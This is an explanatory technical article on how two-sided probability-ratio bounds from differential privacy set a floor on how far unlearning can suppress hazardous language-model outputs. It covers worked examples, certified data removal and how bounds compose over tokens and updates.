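# Two-sided multiplicative bounds on output probabilities and the limit they set on unlearning

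## Probability ratios, max-divergence and differential privacy

A two-sided multiplicative bound guarantees that the probability of every possible output of a randomised system stays within a fixed ratio of its probability under a changed version of the system. The idea comes from differential privacy, the field of computer science concerned with publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. Researchers have since applied it to generative models in work on copyright and on machine unlearning, the removal of particular data or knowledge from a trained model. The bound is attractive as a safety guarantee because it limits how far a probability can rise. But it also limits how far a probability can fall, which is a problem for unlearning hazardous knowledge, where the purpose is to make certain outputs much rarer.

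### Responses, probabilities and updates

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software draws one. This repeats until the response ends. The probability of the complete response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. For a fixed prompt, the model is therefore a probability distribution over all the responses it could give, most of them extremely unlikely. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) also treats generative models as distributions over a finite set of outputs, which can be any size, with a separate distribution for each prompt.

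P is the original model's distribution over responses to a given prompt. P(y) is the probability of a single response y, and P(E) is the total probability of a set of responses E. The most important set here is H, the hazardous responses, for instance every response that contains a workable synthesis route for a nerve agent. H is too large to list, because the same instructions can be worded in countless ways. Its probability under the original model is p = P(H).

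An update is anything that replaces P with a new distribution Q. Examples are fine-tuning (further training on new examples), an unlearning procedure, and a new decoding rule, which changes how the software draws tokens but not the model's weights. The probability of a hazardous response after the update is q = Q(H). The mathematics depends only on P and Q, not on the update method.

### Max-divergence and its two directions

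The natural way to compare the two models on a response y is the ratio Q(y)/P(y). Taking its logarithm puts doubling and halving at equal distances from zero, at +0.69 and −0.69. Max-divergence is the largest log ratio to be found anywhere. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, define it over sets of outputs, which in the present notation gives

D∞(Q‖P) = max over E of ln [ Q(E) / P(E) ],

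with the value infinite if Q can produce something to which P gives probability zero. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, reaches the same quantity as the extreme member of a family of measures called Rényi divergences, and writes it with single outputs in place of sets.

The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, two ordinary and one hazardous, and an update changes their probabilities as follows.

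| Response | P | Q | Q/P | P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ordinary answer | 0.900 | 0.945 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Less common ordinary answer | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Hazardous answer | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 10 |

The largest value of Q/P is 1.05, so D∞(Q‖P) = ln 1.05 ≈ 0.05. The largest value of P/Q is 10, so D∞(P‖Q) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The two differ because the common answer starts with so much probability that gaining everything the other two lose increases it by only 5%. If the update had also moved the hazardous answer's remaining 0.001 to the common answer, D∞(Q‖P) would still be about 0.05, but D∞(P‖Q) would be infinite.

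D∞(Q‖P) therefore measures the largest rise that the update causes, and D∞(P‖Q) the largest fall. Requiring D∞(Q‖P) ≤ ε means that Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E) for every set E. Requiring D∞(P‖Q) ≤ ε means that P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E), and dividing through by e^ε turns this into Q(E) ≥ e^(−ε) P(E). Together the two requirements give the two-sided bound:

e^(−ε) P(E) ≤ Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E) for every set of responses E.

Nobody has to check every set to establish this. If Q(y) ≤ e^ε P(y) for each single response y, then

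Q(E) = Σ Q(y) ≤ Σ e^ε P(y) = e^ε P(E), with both sums running over the responses y in E.

Replacing ≤ with ≥ and ε with −ε in the same line gives the lower bound. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) use this argument in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* to reduce their privacy definition to single outputs whenever the outputs are discrete, as text is. This is also why Mironov's definition, stated for single outputs, agrees with Dwork and Roth's, stated for sets.

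The smallest ε for which the two-sided bound holds behaves like a distance between P and Q. Swapping P and Q does not change it, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so two successive updates with bounds ε₁ and ε₂ stay within ε₁ + ε₂ of the starting point. Ten updates at 0.1 each could therefore multiply a probability by as much as e, about 2.7. Per-token bounds add up in the same way over a response. If a developer bounds only the probability of each next token, at 0.1 per token, a 200-token response could become up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely. The bound therefore has to apply to complete responses if it is to usefully limit changes in what users receive.

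### Differential privacy

In the setting for which Dwork and colleagues devised the definition, a trusted curator holds a dataset with one row per person, runs a randomised algorithm M on it and publishes the result. Two datasets are neighbours if one contains a single person's record that the other lacks. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours X and X′ and every set of outputs E,

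Pr[M(X) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(X′) ∈ E].

The paper first appeared in 2006, when its name for the property was ε-indistinguishability, and the 2016 journal version adopted the present term.

An old survey technique illustrates the definition. A respondent asked whether she has done something illegal tosses a coin in private. On tails she answers truthfully. On heads she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A guilty respondent therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an innocent one with probability 1/4. Dwork and Roth show that the probabilities for guilty and innocent respondents differ by a factor of 3 for either answer, so the procedure is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" is some evidence of guilt but not proof, and the analyst can still estimate how common the behaviour is among the respondents.

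The definition contains only one inequality, which limits how much a probability can increase. Because it must hold for every pair of neighbours in both orders, exchanging X and X′ gives the lower bound. Elkin-Koren and colleagues write out both inequalities. Dwork and Roth state the equivalent condition that the max-divergence is at most ε in each direction.

Privacy needs this symmetry because either of the two neighbouring datasets, one with Alice's record and one without, may be the real one. If some output were a thousand times rarer with her record than without it, anyone who saw that output would have strong evidence that she was absent. Her absence from, say, a register of people who completed a treatment may be as sensitive as her presence. In Mironov's Bayesian formulation, seeing the output cannot shift the odds between the two datasets by more than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1,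 an analyst who starts at even odds ends up at most 52.5% sure that either dataset is the real one.

Many practical algorithms satisfy only a looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant to the right-hand side:

Pr[M(X) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(X′) ∈ E] + δ.

This is still the working definition in current research, for example in *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (2026). The condition without δ is often called pure differential privacy. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) state both halves of the looser condition for a pair of random variables. For every set, the probability under one is at most e^ε times the probability under the other plus δ, and at least e^(−ε) times the other probability minus δ. They present this as the usual test for certified unlearning, where the pair is the unlearned model and a model retrained from scratch without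 the data. For events rarer than δ, the additive term can outweigh the multiplicative one.

When M is a training algorithm, differential privacy uses the same inequalities as a bound between P and Q, but the probabilities come from different sources. M's output is an entire model, and differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probabilities of the possible trained models. This is a model-level certificate, and its probabilities come from the randomness of training. A bound between P and Q is an output-level certificate. It compares two fixed models' responses to a prompt, so its probabilities come from sampling tokens.

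### The ratio bound as a certificate of harmlessness

Mironov calls the simplest reading of differential privacy the "bad outcomes" guarantee. Whichever outputs a person labels as bad, her choice to contribute her record or withhold it changes the probability of a bad output by a factor of at most e^ε, up or down. Dwork and Roth describe the same guarantee as a promise that taking part does not significantly increase the probability of harm.

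The argument is attractive for model updates because it does not need a list of hazards. A developer who tests an updated model for dangerous responses can look only for dangers the team has thought of. The bound ensures that no set of responses becomes more than e^ε times as likely as it was before the update. It therefore covers H however H is defined, including hazards that nobody has yet described.

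If the original model has probability p = 10⁻⁶ of giving a hazardous response to a prompt, and an update has a certified ε of 0.1, the probability after the update is at most 1.105 × 10⁻⁶, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. In ten million responses to that prompt, the original model would give 10 hazardous ones on average and the updated model at most about 11. Elkin-Koren and colleagues describe the same reasoning in copyright. If a model that never saw a protected work is extremely unlikely to infringe it, under differential privacy a model that saw it once is also extremely unlikely to do so.

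The bound also covers the consequences of a response, provided that people and programs treat a given response the same way whichever model produced it. This matters because harm usually comes from somebody acting on the text or another program running it, rather than from the text itself. Dwork and colleagues prove the corresponding result for differential privacy, which is that any further processing of a private output, random or not, keeps the same ε if it has no separate access to the data. Dwork and Roth extend the argument to averages. If each consequence is given a score of zero or more for the damage it does, the expected damage under Q is at most e^ε times the expected damage under P. This holds for any choice of scores, so people who disagree about the scores still get the same bound.

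A guarantee on the difference between probabilities would be much weaker for rare events than one on their ratio. If a certificate guaranteed only that no set of responses changes its probability by more than 0.001, a hazard with probability 10⁻⁶ could still become about a thousand times more likely. Dwork and colleagues chose ratios for a closely related reason. They consider an algorithm that publishes each person's full record with some small probability. Adding or removing one person hardly changes the probability of any set of outputs, but the algorithm exposes somebody on nearly every run once the dataset is large enough. Measured as a ratio, the change is infinite, because an output that contains Alice's record has probability zero when Alice is not in the data.

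Even the ratio bound has three limitations. First, it is relative to P, so if the original model already gives hazardous responses a third of the time, an update with ε = 0.1 may give them slightly more often and still be certified. Dwork and Roth likewise state that differential privacy does not promise unconditional freedom from harm. Second, the factor e^ε is close to 1 + ε only when ε is small. At ε = 5 it is 148, and the hazard in the worked case could go from one response in a million to about one in 6,800. Third, the values of ε add up across responses, by the composition rule that Dwork and colleagues prove for successive private computations. A harm that needs ten separate hazardous responses, each to its own prompt, could become up to e^(10ε) times as likely, which is a factor of 2.7 at ε = 0.1. For a harm that needs only one hazardous response, the expected number of such responses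 grows by a factor of at most e^ε, however many times a user tries.

The argument for harmlessness uses only the upper inequality, Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E). The figure of 11 hazardous responses in ten million, the coverage of unnamed hazards and the limit on expected damage all follow from it, and they would still hold if the update drove q to zero. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed a copyright criterion called near access-freeness. In the max-divergence form used by *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), this criterion is the upper inequality alone, with a "safe" model in place of P. In the worked case, the lower inequality, Q(E) ≥ e^(−ε) P(E), keeps the probability q of the hazardous set at or above 0.905 × 10⁻⁶.

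## The lowest probability a two-sided bound allows

Unlearning a hazard means making q, the probability of a hazardous response after the update, much smaller than p, its probability before. If the update also satisfies a two-sided bound ε, then q has a minimum that depends only on p and ε. The short proof applies to any update method, so neither a better unlearning algorithm nor more computing power can push q below that minimum.

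### Deriving the floor

The argument requires the bound to hold on the prompt in question, with the original model's distribution P as the reference. The bound covers every set of responses, so it applies to both H and its complement, the set of non-hazardous responses. Because probabilities sum to one, the complement has probability 1 − p under the original model and 1 − q under the updated one.

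The lower half of the bound, applied to H, gives what may be called the ratio floor:

q ≥ e^(−ε) p.

The upper half, applied to the complement, gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε (1 − p). Rearranging this gives the complement floor:

q ≥ 1 − e^ε (1 − p).

The complement floor exists because any probability that H loses must go to other responses, and the upper half of the bound limits how much those can gain. Both inequalities must hold, so the suppression floor is the larger of the two values:

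q ≥ max{ e^(−ε) p, 1 − e^ε (1 − p) }.

A developer who needs q to be lower than this cannot also have the certificate. P and Q determine the smallest ε for which a two-sided bound holds, and reducing the probability of H by a large factor makes that ε large whatever else the update does.

Setting the two floors equal gives p (e^ε − e^(−ε)) = e^ε − 1, which simplifies to p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε), where both floors equal 1 / (1 + e^ε). The ratio floor is higher for less likely hazards, and the complement floor is higher for more likely ones. The floors cross at p = 0.525 when ε = 0.1 and at p = 0.731 when ε = 1. When ε = ln 3, they cross at p = 3/4, where the lowest possible q is 1/4. In the coin-tossing survey, the standard example of a procedure that uses its whole privacy allowance, a guilty respondent says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an innocent one with probability 1/4. *Composition Theorems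 for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses the general probabilities, e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and 1 / (e^ε + 1), as the worst case in a proof about how privacy guarantees combine.

Both floors have counterparts elsewhere. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) considers an unlearning procedure whose certificate holds for any two starting models. The certificate implies that the procedure is at most e^ε times as likely to produce a badly performing model from one starting model as from the other, apart from a small additive term. The ratio floor follows from the same step. The complement floor appears in the theory of imprecise probability, which works with sets of distributions instead of a single one. In the pari-mutuel model, as *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) defines it, an event with baseline probability p has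 an upper limit of cp, for some constant c above 1. The matching lower limit is cp − (c − 1), or zero if that is negative. With c = e^ε, this is 1 − e^ε (1 − p). The complement floor therefore holds even when a certificate gives only the upper half of the bound.

### An update that reaches the floor

The floor is exact because a simple update reaches it. With q equal to the floor, the update multiplies the probability of every hazardous response by q/p and that of every other response by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The new probabilities sum to one, and the two-sided bound only needs to be checked for these two ratios.

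If the ratio floor is higher, q/p is exactly e^(−ε), the lowest ratio allowed for hazardous responses. The ratio for non-hazardous responses is above 1 and at most e^ε, because q also satisfies the complement floor. If the complement floor is higher, the ratio for non-hazardous responses is exactly e^ε, and the ratio for hazardous ones is between e^(−ε) and 1. With p = 0.001 and ε = 1, for example, the update cuts the probability of each hazardous response to 37% of its former value and raises that of every other response by about 0.06%.

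In *General Inferential Limits Under Differential and Pufferfish Privacy*, Bailie and Gong (2024) similarly describe pure differential privacy as an interval of measures, in which each permitted distribution lies between a scaled-down and a scaled-up copy of another. They derive limits on statistical inference from this and show that those limits are also tight. They also note that the distance between two distributions, measured by the largest log ratio in either direction, is zero only if the distributions are identical, so a certificate with ε = 0 rules out any unlearning.

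The ratio floor applies to every part of H, down to a single response. Each of the most dangerous instructions must therefore keep at least e^(−ε) of its original probability, so a developer cannot remove them completely while accepting a modest cut overall. The bound also limits expected damage from both above and below. Whichever damage scores the developer assigns to responses, expected damage cannot fall by more than a factor of e^ε.

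Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove the closest published result, though they study an attack rather than unlearning. Their attacker alters up to k training records to steer a randomised training algorithm towards a chosen model. The attacker tries to minimise the expected value of a non-negative cost that measures how far the trained model is from that target. If the algorithm is ε-differentially private, the attacker cannot reduce the expected cost below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data. The proof applies the ratio inequality to the set of models whose cost exceeds a given threshold, then integrates over all thresholds.

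Ma and colleagues present this as a defence, because an attacker can never reduce a positive expected cost to zero. The same inequality applies to anyone trying to reduce the cost. If the cost is a trained model's probability of giving a hazardous response, and a safety team changes k training records, the theorem limits how far the team can lower that probability. The expectation is over the randomness of training, so this is a limit on a model-level certificate, but the floor follows from the ratio inequality in the same way.

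### Rare hazards

For a hazard that the original model produces once in a thousand responses, the complement floor is irrelevant at any ordinary value of ε. At ε = 0.1, for example, it is negative. The table gives the ratio floor for p = 10⁻³. The last column shows how far the probability of another response could rise from 10⁻⁷ under the same certificate.

| ε | Largest possible cut (e^ε) | Lowest q from p = 10⁻³ | Highest probability for a response that started at 10⁻⁷ |
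|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2.3 | 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6.9 | 990 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 13.8 | 980,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.098 |

Reducing the minimum probability by another factor of ten requires raising ε by ln 10, or about 2.3. At ε = 0.1, a model that gave 1,000 hazardous answers in a million responses must still give at least 905. At ε = 1, it must still give at least 368. That reduction would show up as an improvement in an evaluation, but it is no use if the answers are dangerous enough.

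Only the values of ε at the top of the table make a certificate reassuring. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, note that privacy researchers want ε well below 1, although deployed systems commonly use values far above 1. A developer who used such large values would get more suppression, but the certificate would guarantee correspondingly less about the model's other possible outputs.

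### Hazards that are the model's usual answer

When the model normally gives the hazardous response, the complement floor is much stricter than the ratio floor. Suppose a model answers a dangerous question 99 times in 100 and refuses once, and an update has ε = 1. The ratio floor would allow q to fall to 0.364. But under the certificate, the probability of refusal can rise only from 0.01 to 0.027, so q must be at least 0.973. If the model originally answered 90% of the time, the probability of refusal could rise from 0.10 to 0.27, and q could fall to 0.73.

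The ε needed to lower a hazard's probability from p to q is the larger of ln(p/q) and ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]. Halving a probability of 10⁻³ requires ε = 0.69. Lowering one from 0.99 to 0.5, about the same proportional cut, requires ε = 3.9, because the total probability of all other responses must rise fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.5.

For deep suppression, the ratio floor again sets the limit, even if the hazardous response was once the usual one. Reducing its probability from 0.99 to 10⁻⁶ requires ε = 13.8, which would allow the total probability of the non-hazardous responses to grow by a factor of nearly a million, when it needs to grow only by a factor of 100. The complement floor therefore matters most for partial cuts to common outputs, where it blocks even the moderate improvement that a developer might have accepted as a first step.

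### What a larger ε costs

A larger ε allows a hazard's probability to be cut further, but it also allows other responses to become much more likely. Cutting a hazard from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ needs a factor of a million, so ε must be at least ln 10⁶ ≈ 13.8. The two-sided bound then allows any other response to become up to a million times as likely. Suppose the hazard is a nerve-agent synthesis, and the original model also gives, with probability 10⁻⁷, a usable protocol for growing a pathogen. After the update, the model could give that protocol with probability 0.1 and the certificate would still hold. For any set of responses E that began with a probability above 10⁻⁶, the upper limit e^ε P(E) is greater than one, so it places no constraint on how likely those responses can become.

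Such a rise need not happen. The rescaling update that takes the hazard from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ multiplies the probability of every other response by only about 1.01, because together those responses already had 99% of the probability. But confirming this requires comparing P and Q directly. The certificate alone can't rule out such a rise, even though it was meant to cover dangers that nobody had thought to check.

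The drawback comes from using one ε for both directions. The update needs an ε of 13.8 for the fall and about 0.01 for the largest rise, and a symmetric certificate must use the larger figure. The certificate must therefore allow an unknown hazard to become more likely by the same factor that the developer needs to suppress the known one.

### Telling the two models apart

Statisticians have another way of reading ε, which explains why a small value and successful unlearning conflict. Suppose that an observer knows both distributions, sees one response and has to guess which model produced it. The observer can make two kinds of error: guessing "updated" when the response came from the original model (a false alarm), or guessing "original" when it came from the updated one (a missed detection). Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, show that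 pure ε-differential privacy is equivalent to two limits on these error rates, which hold for every possible rule for guessing:

false alarm + e^ε × missed detection ≥ 1,

e^ε × false alarm + missed detection ≥ 1.

If the two error rates are equal, each must be at least 1 / (1 + e^ε). This minimum is 47.5% at ε = 0.1, close to the 50% of a coin toss, and 27% at ε = 1. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) plots the minimum, which is almost zero once ε reaches 5, and concludes that differential privacy cannot give strong protection at that level.

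Suppose the observer guesses "original" when the response is hazardous and "updated" otherwise. The false-alarm rate is then the original model's probability of a harmless response, 1 − p, and the missed-detection rate is the updated model's probability of a hazardous one, q. Substituting these rates into the first inequality gives (1 − p) + e^ε q ≥ 1, which is the ratio floor. The second gives e^ε (1 − p) + q ≥ 1, which is the complement floor. So the suppression floor is the same limit that keeps an observer from identifying the model. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) uses the term "trade-off function" for the lowest achievable missed-detection rate at each false-alarm rate. As a function of 1 − p, the suppression floor is the trade-off function for a pure ε guarantee.

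Successfully unlearning a common output makes the original and updated models easy to tell apart. If the original gave the hazardous answer 99% of the time and the updated model gives it 0.1% of the time, an observer who guesses "original" whenever that answer appears and "updated" otherwise is wrong about 1% of the time on the original model and 0.1% on the updated one. An ε of 0.1 would require the two models to be nearly indistinguishable, so the updated model would still have to give the hazardous answer at least about 98.9% of the time.

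When the hazard is rare, however, a large ε does not mean that the observer usually succeeds. If the hazard's probability is cut from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, almost every response from either model is harmless, and an observer who starts at even odds guesses the model correctly only 50.05% of the time. The two-sided bound still requires ε ≥ 13.8, because it depends on the most revealing response that could occur. An observer who saw a hazardous response would have million-to-one odds that it came from the original model. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, treat the log ratio as a random quantity that varies with the response. Pure differential privacy limits its largest and smallest values, however rarely they occur.

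Several recent definitions of unlearning require a visible difference from the unwanted source. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, study which training examples to remove to eliminate the influence of a whole domain, such as toxic language. They require the edited data to be easy to tell from the unwanted distribution and hard to tell from the distribution to be kept. A two-sided bound between P and Q instead requires the unlearned model to be hard to tell from the original, even on hazardous material. The position paper *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) proposes judging unlearning by outputs, with an "admission rate" that must fall below one threshold on the material to be forgotten and stay above another on the material to be kept. If the rate on the material to be forgotten must fall from 0.9 to 0.01, no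 two-sided bound with ε below 4.5 can hold between the original and unlearned models.

Privacy research often defines successful unlearning in terms of what an adversary cannot distinguish. In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) score an unlearning method by how well an adversary can tell deleted examples from ones the model never saw, and they prove that retraining from scratch gets a score of no leakage. Their standard is a model trained without the data, so a method isn't penalized for changing the original model a lot.

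### Adding up over tokens and updates

A developer might try to avoid the floor by certifying a bound on each token instead of on the whole response. Per-token bounds add up, so a bound of ε on each token guarantees only a bound of Tε on a response of T tokens, and the floor drops to e^(−Tε) p.

With ε = 0.05 per token and 500 tokens, the total is 25 and the factor is e^25, or about 7 × 10^10. A hazard with probability 10⁻³ could fall to 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, far lower than most developers would need. But the bound also allows increases by this factor. A 500-token response that the original model would give once in a trillion attempts could appear in 7% of the updated model's responses, even if no single token's probability changed by more than about 5%.

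These extremes require text in which the next token is uncertain. Each token's probability has its own complement floor, which at ε = 0.05 is stricter than the floor from bounding that probability directly once the probability exceeds 0.51. If a model has almost memorised a 500-token passage, and assigns each token a probability of 0.99 given those before it, the per-token bound allows each 0.99 to fall only to 0.9895. The probability of the whole passage can then fall by at most 23% or rise by at most about 28%. A per-token certificate may therefore permit very large changes in the probability of less predictable text while preventing the removal of a passage that the model recites.

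Per-token control is common in private text generation. *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models* (2022) mixes every next-token distribution with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. *DP-Fusion* (2025) adjusts a mixing weight at each token to keep a related divergence under a limit, and reports the result over 100 generated tokens. Such a system can have a small bound per token but a very large one for the complete response.

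Kairouz and colleagues show that simple addition is the best general rule for pure guarantees, because some sequences of k steps, each with bound ε, reach a total of exactly kε. The total grows more slowly if the certificate allows some additive slack. By an earlier theorem that they quote, 500 steps at 0.05 with a slack of 10⁻⁶ have a total ε of about 7.2 instead of 25. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that practical privacy accounting relies on other measures such as Rényi divergence, partly for this reason. But a slack of 10⁻⁶ can be larger than the entire probability of a hazard, so the lower total does not limit the probability of rare outputs.

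The bounds for successive updates add up in the same way. Huang and Canonne prove that k unlearning requests handled one after another, each with bound ε, have a total bound of kε. Their theorem covers algorithms that leave the model unchanged when there is nothing to delete and that store no extra information about the training data. Ma and colleagues apply the same sum to data poisoning and show that an attacker must alter at least (ln τ)/ε training records to reduce the expected cost by a factor of τ. In their experiments, the attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough records, but they achieved less than the theory allows.

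The same formula gives the number of updates a safety team would need. At ε = 0.1 per update, reducing a rare hazard by a factor of a million takes at least 139 updates. Reducing a hazard from 0.99 to 10⁻⁶ takes at least 171, because the complement floor restricts the early updates. The first 39 only reduce it to about 0.51. Each update would have a reassuring certificate when compared with the model just before it, but by the end some unmonitored response could be more than a million times as likely as it was in the original model.

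## What the updated model is compared with

The floor of e^(−ε) p comes from comparing the updated model with the original one, which gives the hazardous answer with probability p. Researchers who certify the deletion of training data instead compare the updated model with one retrained from scratch without that data. If the retrained model gives that answer with probability r, then by the same argument, the floor is about e^(−ε) r. When r is tiny, even a certificate with a small ε requires deep suppression.

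### Retraining as the reference

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, introduced the definition that most later work builds on. A randomised training algorithm A turns a dataset D into a model. A removal procedure M takes the trained model, the dataset and a record x to delete, and returns a new model. M performs ε-certified removal if, for every dataset, every record and every set T of possible models,

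e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D without x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε.

The looser (ε, δ) form requires each of these two probabilities to be at most e^ε times the other plus the slack δ.

Huang and Canonne use a variant that Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh published in 2021, which covers the deletion of a whole set of records U. Guo and colleagues' procedure needs the full training set at deletion time, but this variant can use the deleted records and a short stored summary of the rest. It compares the updated model with one trained without U and then passed through the same unlearning algorithm with an empty deletion request. The earliest definitions required ε = 0, meaning exactly the same distribution of models as retraining, and Huang and Canonne credit a 2019 paper with the first probabilistic relaxation.

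Suppose a model gives a hazardous response to some prompt with probability p = 0.2, and the developer deletes the documents the model learned the response from. The table shows what a pure certificate with ε = 1 allows under each reference.

| Reference | Its probability of H | Lowest q | Highest q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2 | 0.074 | 0.54 |
| Retrained model, if only the deleted documents taught the hazard | 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
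| Retrained model, if the remaining data still teach it | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.14 |

In the second row, the certificate requires q to fall by a factor of at least 73,000. No update could satisfy both of the first two rows, because the first requires q to be above 0.07 and the second requires it to be below 0.000003. So a developer who reports "ε = 1" without naming the reference has said almost nothing about how likely the hazard still is.

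The third row allows a cut by a factor of 11 at most. Cutting the probability from r = 0.05 to 10⁻⁶ would need ε = 10.8, which is too large to limit other responses usefully. The alternative is to delete more documents until r itself is low enough, but this may also remove much of the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry or biology.

Another drawback is that measuring r requires retraining, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. A developer can estimate p just by sampling from the original model. A deletion certificate can therefore be valid even when nobody knows whether the second or third row applies.

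### When the remaining data still teach the hazard

The third row is probably the common case for knowledge that appears in many places. Hsu and colleagues tested unlearning on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by deleting half the training images of one class. The original classifier recognised every deleted image. A classifier retrained without those images still recognised 90.5% of them, because it had learned the class from the remaining half. If r is that share, a certificate with ε = 0.1 would require the unlearned classifier to recognise at least 89.5% of the deleted images.

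Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison for text in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, although they were studying factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, on Wikipedia articles that included 231 science articles written after its original training data ended. Then they had it write articles on those topics and used an automatic checker to measure the share of its claims that the real articles supported. The share was 56.1% for this model and 52.6% for a version fine-tuned only on older Wikipedia articles. For 124 articles about AI products, most of which did not exist when GPT-J was first trained, the shares were 37.7% and 30.3%.

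The checker's scores matched human ratings only loosely, and it gave some credit for vague or easily guessed claims. But the gaps suggest that deleting the articles would remove only a small part of the correct information the model can produce about the topics. A synthesis route is more specific than most of Wikipedia's content on malaria therapy, so r could be far lower for a hazard documented in only a few places. The value of r depends on how many other documents contain the missing steps, or enough of the underlying science for the model to derive them.

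### Distributions of models and distributions of responses

The table treated q and r as fixed numbers, but a deletion certificate is a model-level certificate, so what it implies for responses holds only on average over training runs. If each possible model θ gives a hazardous response with probability Q_θ(H), then

average q = Σ Pr[unlearning gives θ] × Q_θ(H) ≥ e^(−ε) Σ Pr[retraining gives θ] × Q_θ(H) = e^(−ε) × average r.

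Users, however, receive a single model. Suppose one retraining run in a thousand produces a model that gives the hazardous answer half the time, and all other runs produce models that never give it. The average r is then 0.0005. At ε = 1, a certified procedure could produce the bad model in up to 2.7 runs in a thousand. The model the developer releases has q = 0.5 or q = 0, and neither value is between e^(−1) and e times the average.

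A single released model can therefore fall below the floor, but the certificate limits how often this happens. Let T be the set of models with Q_θ(H) below 10⁻⁶. If retraining produces a model in T once in 10,000 runs, certified unlearning with ε = 1 does so at most 2.7 times in 10,000. A developer could run the procedure thousands of times and release the model with the lowest Q_θ(H), but that selection makes it a different procedure with a weaker guarantee. Under the usual composition rule, choosing among N runs gives a guarantee of only Nε.

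*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) restates certified removal for sets of outputs on each given input, rather than sets of models. Its probabilities still include the randomness of training, so it gives the averaged guarantee again rather than an output-level certificate. Hsu and colleagues prove that particular pairs of models can be easier to tell apart than the certificate suggests. Once an unlearned and a retrained model have been drawn, the probabilities that a slightly altered input fools each of them can differ by a factor of more than e^(2ε), with a chance governed by 2δ / (1 − e^(−ε)). That chance is about 3 in 100,000 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and zero for a pure certificate. Their experiments, mostly on methods with no certificate, found larger gaps. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the deleted images had slightly altered versions that the unlearned classifier recognised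 more often than the retrained one did.

### Why one fixed set of weights cannot be the reference

A developer who already has a trained model might want a model-level certificate against exactly that model. A pure certificate of this kind permits no change, whatever the value of ε. Let w₀ be the original weights. As a distribution over models, the reference gives w₀ probability 1 and all other weights together probability 0. The upper half of the bound then gives

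Pr[updated weights ≠ w₀] ≤ e^ε × 0 = 0.

The update has to return w₀ every time or, with slack δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. An output-level certificate avoids this problem because token sampling supplies the randomness, even when both models are fixed.

The same difficulty arises if retraining is deterministic, since unlearning would then have to reproduce the retrained weights exactly. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which each training record affects a separate weight. Retraining without a record leaves its weight at exactly zero. If the removal procedure instead leaves a tiny non-zero value, anyone who reads the weights can tell that the record was once in the data.

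Their solution is to make training random from the start. For a linear classifier, the method works as follows.

1. The developer adds a random linear term, b·w, to the training loss, where w is the vector of weights and b is drawn once, and trains to the minimum.
2. When a deletion request arrives, the removal procedure takes one Newton step. It uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where the minimum would be without the deleted record, and jumps there.
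3. The jump lands slightly off the true minimum, so a small gradient remains. Guo and colleagues prove that its length is at most some ε′, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training records.
4. The new weights would be the exact minimum for a slightly different b, shifted by the leftover gradient. If the noise distribution is wide enough that a shift of length ε′ changes its density by a factor of at most e^ε, the unlearned and retrained models satisfy the two-sided bound.

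For least-squares regression, the Newton step is exact, so no noise is needed and ε = 0. Otherwise, the bound on the leftover gradient grows in proportion to the number of deletions. A developer who fixed the noise at training time can therefore delete only a limited number of records before the certificate becomes weak.

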